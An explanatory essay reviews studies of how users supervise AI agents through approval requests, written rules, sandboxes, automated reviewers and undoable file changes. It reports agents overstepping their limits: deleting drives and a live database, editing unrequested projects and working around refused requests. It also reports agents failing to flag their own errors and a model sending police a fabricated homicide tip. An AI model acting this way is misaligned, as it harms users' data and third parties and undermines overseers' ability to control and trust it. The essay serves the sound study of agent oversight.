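Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten working code and leaked passwords. In 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data.

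Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. At least six reports involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the application around it to 218, so problems with user review were the least common of the three causes.

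These counts can't show how often agents fail, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show how much automatic approval changes the risk. If the 80 reports came from 1 million sessions with automatic approval and the other 210 from 10 million sessions without it, the rates would be 80 and 21 reports per million sessions. If the session totals were reversed, the rates would be 8 and 210, and automatic approval would look much safer. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a lost paragraph, and they can't report a leaked password if they don't know it leaked.

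The reports are better evidence of how things go wrong. In 68 percent of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. A user who relies on the agent to point out its own mistakes will therefore miss many of them.

### Routine clicking and time pressure

Two studies from late 2026 asked people who use coding agents how they handle approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers.

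In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This is *approval fatigue*, or habituation to repeated approval requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike.

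Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 percent approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, because a careful user would also approve 93 percent of requests if 93 percent were harmless. To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher would need to know whether the rejected requests were the harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36 percent for using the internet or connected services and 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Approving a request without close review is sensible when an agent wants to look up a public manual, but harder to defend when it wants to read passwords.

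Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers can read code and return to it later, but to judge a request they have to predict what an action will do. Developers who inspected code line by line, however, were more careful about approving some types of action, including destructive commands.

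Developers who knew about the dangers did not review requests more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more ambitious work may both see more go wrong and face more requests, and some may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it. The survey can't separate these explanations or show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

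Time pressure makes people read less. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that an agent that needs a click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. Approving each action by hand removes part of the benefit of using an agent, so people are most tempted to stop reading when the agent would be most useful.

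Both studies relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because people finished implausibly fast. Logs of what people clicked and how long they took would be better evidence.

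### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

An agent can also do unwanted things without breaking any rule, because its permissions specify where it may act but not which changes the user wants there. One interviewee gave an agent access to a folder of several projects and asked it to change one, but it changed others too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

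Rejecting a request can be as ambiguous as approving one. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Finding a safer way to the same result is welcome if the user objected only to one risky command, but it ignores the objection if the user didn't want that result at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between "you may not read this file" and "do nothing that requires my password".

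### An experiment with rules written in advance

People who tire of answering requests could decide the answers beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

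One group approved or rejected every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged beforehand. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
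|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on rules and requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action. The gap was 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between own rules and automated review was less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Own rules reduced the number of requests by about 40 percent, but the time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

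Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant made its request. People then usually approved the request. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 because the participant approved them and 15 because an "allow" rule permitted them.

It is less clear why these people said yes so much more often than the others. Part of the reason is that anyone who chose "never" saw no request, which left the more permissive participants to answer it. But that can't explain the whole gap. When the assistant tried to read private messages, 12 of the 34 people who were asked about every action let it (35 percent). In the own-rules group, 19 of 35 let it (54 percent), even counting the ten whose rule blocked it. Of those 19, 17 approved the request and two had an "allow" rule. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already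 taken precautions, but the experiment did not test this. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, so the feeling was a poor guide to what the assistant was doing.

Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it. This included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller may welcome, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked about every action allowed it. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from people who approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. People in the own-rules group were later asked 56 times to approve overreach that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

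The money and messages were imaginary, and a person spending real money might hesitate longer. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the gap was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

### The costs of other remedies

An *isolated workspace*, or sandbox, lets an agent act freely within limits that the computer enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that isolation reduced approval requests by 84 percent in the company's own use of Claude Code. The agent can change files only in permitted folders and connect only to approved websites, and it asks the user when it needs something outside these limits. Someone who used to answer 100 requests would answer 16, each about an attempt to leave the workspace, so a request would again merit attention. Anthropic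 did not report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully or whether the agent took fewer harmful actions.

Isolation makes an agent less flexible. Zhong and colleagues describe workspaces that blocked ordinary jobs such as testing a program. The application then repeatedly offered to run the command outside the workspace, and some users responded by switching the protection off. Files inside the workspace also remain exposed, and the limits protect only what the user excluded. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in July 2025 in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database because its workspace allowed it to change the database. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, revised its designs after failures at their boundaries. The company still argues for fixed limits on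 files, networks and programs over reliance on approval requests or the model's own safeguards. It lists options from a sandbox around each command to a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Stronger isolation takes more work to set up.

Rules written in advance take less effort to apply, but they work only if software enforces them. Many products accept rules in ordinary language and pass them to the model as instructions. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model did not follow the user's instructions. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model received during a long session. Rules also tend to loosen, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission, and Wang and colleagues found no principled way to narrow permissions again in current products. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion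 protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

*Automated review* uses another model to check each action. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions and passed eight of the 11 necessary ones without asking participants. Participants then approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions it had flagged. Better detection would not have helped, because the model had already flagged them all. It could have blocked the actions instead of asking, but then participants who wanted the airport call would have lost it.

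The seven actions were also easy to recognise from a plain description. In a real product, the reviewer has to judge a build command from much the same text the user sees. Wang and colleagues add that someone who can mislead the agent with text planted on a web page may be able to mislead the reviewer too. Users rarely see what an automated reviewer has let through, so they have little chance to notice its mistakes.

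When an agent's actions are reversible, people can judge what it did instead of what it proposes to do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. Without the new file system, Claude Code caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With it, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the task, but the original files were intact and the user could still reject the changes.

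No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether users would have caught the three remaining cases. A list of changes at the end of a session could become one more screen people click through. On 112 routine tasks, the system did reduce requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and its requests named the file the agent wanted to open instead of showing only a command. In the build example, the programmer would have seen a question about the private key.

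Some actions cannot be undone, such as reading a password or sending an email. The system asks before the agent takes these actions, so careful approval still matters. But users would get far fewer requests, and a larger share would concern something serious. This is close to what developers want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, 59 percent of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them.

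### Actions that the agent finds

Users usually discover the unexpected uses of an ordinary chatbot, but an agent can come across one by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. The cases included reaching restricted data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

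Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it reached a page about the homicide, which had a form for tips from the public. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

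Nobody had asked Claude to send the police a tip or suggested that it use the form. The page's text box and button were signifiers meant to show witnesses how to submit a tip, and they worked equally well for a model searching for a task. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of. Listing the permitted actions instead would have stopped the tip, but it would also have prevented most of the tasks that the test was meant to produce.

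An approval request might have stopped the message, since few people would knowingly send the police an invented sighting. But the test was automated, and a person approving hundreds of form submissions on random websites could easily have missed this one. Once the message had reached the police, it could not be undone. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Until then, it cannot use those evaluations to see what its agents would do on a real website.
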